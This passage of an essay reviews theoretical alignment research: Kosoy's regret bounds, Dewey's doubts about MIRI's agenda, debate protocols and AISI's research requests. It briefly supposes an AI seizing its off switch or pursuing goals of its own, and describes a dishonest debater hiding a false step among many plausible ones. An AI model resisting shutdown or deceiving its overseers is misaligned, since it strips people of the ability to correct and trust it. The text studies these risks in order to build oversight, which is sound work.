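Byrnes suggested that Kosoy uses ideal Bayesian agents as a benchmark, so that theorists would prove theorems about the ideal agent and then compare practical algorithms with it. Kosoy replied with the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret (regret averaged over the environments in a prior) that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She believes that this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, but that nobody yet knows the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

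The claim is almost impossible to refute, because every algorithm has low regret under some prior. For example, an agent that always presses the left button has no regret under a prior that is certain left is best. The claim therefore depends on what counts as a natural prior, and there is no agreed definition. It still raises the good question of what kinds of worlds deep learning handles well. Learning theorists study this too, and Kosoy cites a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues about what three-layer networks can learn.

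Byrnes's main objection was that regret bounds seem to solve hard problems too easily. If an AI provably earns almost the highest possible reward, as a regret bound guarantees, and seizing its off switch would lower that reward, then it won't seize the switch. Byrnes wrote that it felt as if corrigibility "got magically pulled out of a hat". He suspected that any AI able to invent new concepts would have to pursue goals of its own while it learned. If so, proving a regret bound for it would require dealing with those goals, and asking for the bound would only move the hard part of the problem into the proof.

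Kosoy's order of work also affects how soon her results could become practical. She first asks how much data a problem needs, then looks for algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and only then for algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the length of the hypotheses' descriptions. With 30-bit descriptions there are about a billion hypotheses, so an algorithm that took one step for each would need a billion steps. An algorithm that is polynomial in description length might need only 30³, or 27,000. She is willing to study problems that are intractable in general if they might be tractable in realistic cases, as happened with deep learning, where finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-complete in the worst case but training usually works.

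### Dewey's doubts

Dewey used MIRI's term "highly reliable agent design" for research that seeks a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that an advanced AI nobody understood would be dangerous. But he saw only about a 20% chance that this research, in a mature form, would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if there were little other alignment research. He lowered his estimate to 10% when he allowed for other research. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

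One of Dewey's reasons was that he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor were the obvious candidates, but the most he could find was that two accomplished machine learning researchers considered AIXI a useful source of inspiration. *MIRI's Approach* gives a somewhat stronger example. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. Such encouragement is a benefit, but a much smaller one than giving engineers a design they can approximate.

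Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already used, such as preferring simple models and searching through possible futures. He preferred to compare MIRI's research to the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon. Probability theory helps people who would never try to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. But these three examples are famous successes, so we can learn little from them about how often attempts at basic theory succeed.

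Dewey also suspected that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that made an ideal agent attractive, though he had gathered no evidence about this. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, published three years later, is an example, because its safety depends on very improbable hypotheses that an approximation would probably ignore.

His last reason was that few AI researchers were enthusiastic. He took this seriously as evidence, though he thought a similar argument would have misled him about MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure that work was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't think these explained the AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm, because the reviewers in 2016 had generally understood what MIRI was trying to do. He still wanted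 Open Philanthropy to fund some of the research, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

### Guarantees in the limit and a fixed system

The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably", which a guarantee in the limit can't establish. Kosoy has partly answered this objection by letting the discount factor approach 1, so the theorem describes a series of agents that look further and further ahead instead of following one agent forever. Each agent's regret includes its losses from the first step on, so if regret vanishes, every agent far enough along in the series does well over its whole life.

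Without a rate, however, nobody can tell whether a horizon of a million steps is long enough for an agent's regret to be small. Kosoy compares her approach to the study of running time, where computer scientists first work out how an algorithm scales and only later consider inputs of a particular size. But a typical result about running time includes a rate, such as n², so proving only that regret vanishes is more like proving that a program eventually stops.

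### What changes when computation is limited

More seriously, realizability fails when the agent has to run on a real computer. The agent must work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, so every hypothesis has to be easier to compute than the agent. The world contains the agent, so it can't be one of the agent's hypotheses.

The theorems give no guarantee, rather than a weaker one, when the truth has zero prior probability. A Bayesian predictor's extra loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the truth's prior probability. This limit rises by only 0.69 each time w halves, but there is no limit when w is zero.

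A weaker guarantee still holds for prediction. As with expert advice, the same limit applies when one compares the predictor with the best hypothesis in its class, whatever produces the data. If the best fast program in the class loses 100,000 units over a million bits and has a prior probability of 2^(−1000), the predictor loses at most 100,693 units. So a predictor restricted to fast programs still predicts almost as well as the best of them.

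Nothing comparable holds for agents in general. In the earlier example with alternating observations, a policy with low regret under every hypothesis still lost a unit at every step. A bounded agent therefore faces a different kind of problem from an ideal one, and a theorem about AIXI can't be treated as an approximate version of a theorem about a real system.

Kosoy answers that the idealization itself exposed this problem. AIXI has it because it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. The agent in Newcomb's problem has it too, because simulating a predictor that simulates the agent would be circular. Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at infra-Bayesianism by thinking about logical uncertainty, which had first interested people because of puzzles like Newcomb's. This abstract research led to the finite regret bounds that she and Appel published in 2025.

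This answer is good but incomplete, because finding out where a guarantee fails doesn't repair it. Learning theorists also didn't need AIXI to notice the problem. As Kosoy acknowledges, they have a rich theory of what happens in classification and online prediction when the truth is outside the learner's class. They know much less about this case in reinforcement learning, and her work on AIXI's shortcomings has helped to fill that gap.

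Kosoy thinks a learning problem can be tractable even with a huge number of hypotheses. There are exponentially many Markov decision processes with a given small number of states, but efficient algorithms can still learn which one is true by exploiting the structure that the processes share. AIXI's difficulty is that a single hypothesis can take arbitrarily long to run, or never finish. Kosoy hopes to find a rich but tractable prior, which she calls a "frugal universal prior", and its hypotheses would need to share this kind of structure.

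### Debate, from perfect debaters to efficient ones

The history of AI safety via debate shows how an idealized result can become more practical. In this method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who won. Geoffrey Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the advisers from the MIRI reviews.

Suppose one AI states the sum of a million numbers and another says the sum is wrong. The first must then state the total of each half of the list, and the second picks the half it thinks contains the error. After 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can check. If the first AI was lying, at least one of its totals was wrong in every round, so its opponent could always find an error. If it was honest, the last number will be correct.

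Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks a single unopposed argument can settle only questions in NP, which theorists believe is much smaller.

Perfect debaters may need exponential time, though. A dishonest AI could break a false claim into a thousand plausible steps, one of them wrong, so that no real opponent could find the error and the honest side would lose. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. A 2025 version dealt with the hidden error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true.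 The prover then chooses which part to examine next. In equilibrium, where neither AI could do better by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the drawbacks of this version. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The result must also be stable, which roughly means it can't depend on any single piece of evidence, and the protocol excludes the counterarguments that the 2018 version allowed. The proof that a good estimator exists still uses an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects this is unavoidable and invites theorists to prove it or find a counterexample.

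The version with efficient debaters keeps the competition between two AIs and the method of breaking a large claim into parts that a limited judge can check. The guarantee now needs extra assumptions, and part of the proof is still intractable. This is better evidence for the defence than chess is, because the subject is alignment and the theorists who improved the result worked directly from the idealized version.

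But the 2018 result had an advantage that most work on AIXI lacks. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power but limited the judge's, which kept the problem interesting because an unlimited judge could have answered the question alone. They also stated their result in terms that complexity theorists already used.

### What the Alignment Project asks theorists to do

AISI wrote this agenda for the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. In *Learning Theory*, another part of the agenda, AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest AI systems, rather than about "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". It also asks for a computable prior that favors simple hypotheses and allows planning in time polynomial in a hypothesis's description length. This is much like Kosoy's frugal prior, and the page cites two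 of her proposals as examples. AISI has therefore adopted a problem that came out of work on AIXI while rejecting AIXI-like agents as a solution.

Other requests are closer to current practice. AISI asks whether theorists can limit how quickly a model forgets its safety training during further training. It also wants methods that let an AI decline to answer unsafe questions while keeping its regret bounded. It notes that the usual regret bounds apply only on average, so they don't rule out a single catastrophic error. Plaut's work on mentors is motivated by the same concern.

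AISI's requests to complexity theorists leave more room for impractical results. On estimating the probability of rare failures, it writes that "even a galactic algorithm would be great", meaning an algorithm that beats its rivals only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Under the heading "moonshots", it recommends Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds and Nayebi's work on alignment as agreement. It also warns that exact Bayesian reasoning takes exponential time even for fairly small problems, and suggests the weaker goal of an AI whose answers certain tests cannot distinguish from the ideal ones.

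These pages show that one important funder accepts intractable algorithms for some purposes, as long as the problem is precise and connected to real systems. They describe what the funder would like theorists to do, so they aren't evidence that theorists are doing it.

### When proofs become cheap

If the value of idealized work lies in its definitions, AI may be making that value easier to see. In his 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that finding the right concepts was always the hard part of mathematics, but that the profession gave credit mainly for theorems. He describes one of his own best theorems as easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. Rewarding theorems worked because anyone who solved a famous problem had usually found new concepts along the way. AI has broken this link, since it can produce a proof without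 developing concepts that other people can use.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, makes a similar point, calling theorems and proofs "the residue of the work, not its product". The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, who thinks mathematicians may focus more on choosing research directions, creating definitions and judging which ideas matter.

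None of these writers is discussing alignment, but their argument would change how to weigh the complaints in the 2016 reviews. If proofs are easy to produce, the complaint that a graduate student could have derived the results in a day or two would matter less, and the complaint that nothing showed MIRI's definitions to be the right ones would matter more.

Definitions may not stay scarce either. Kearns and Roth (2026), who work on the theory of machine learning, used AI tools to write a mathematical paper in three weeks instead of the usual months. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, they report that the AI turned their informal intuitions into precise definitions and statements, but made mistakes they had to correct. They already knew the general outline of the proofs, and they still had to decide which ideas were worth making precise.

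Bessis also quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks it is "impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". In Scholze's view, mathematicians need to find problems they can't solve without a new concept. Logical induction came about in roughly this way, when MIRI's researchers found that their methods for respecting logic and for learning frequencies didn't work together.
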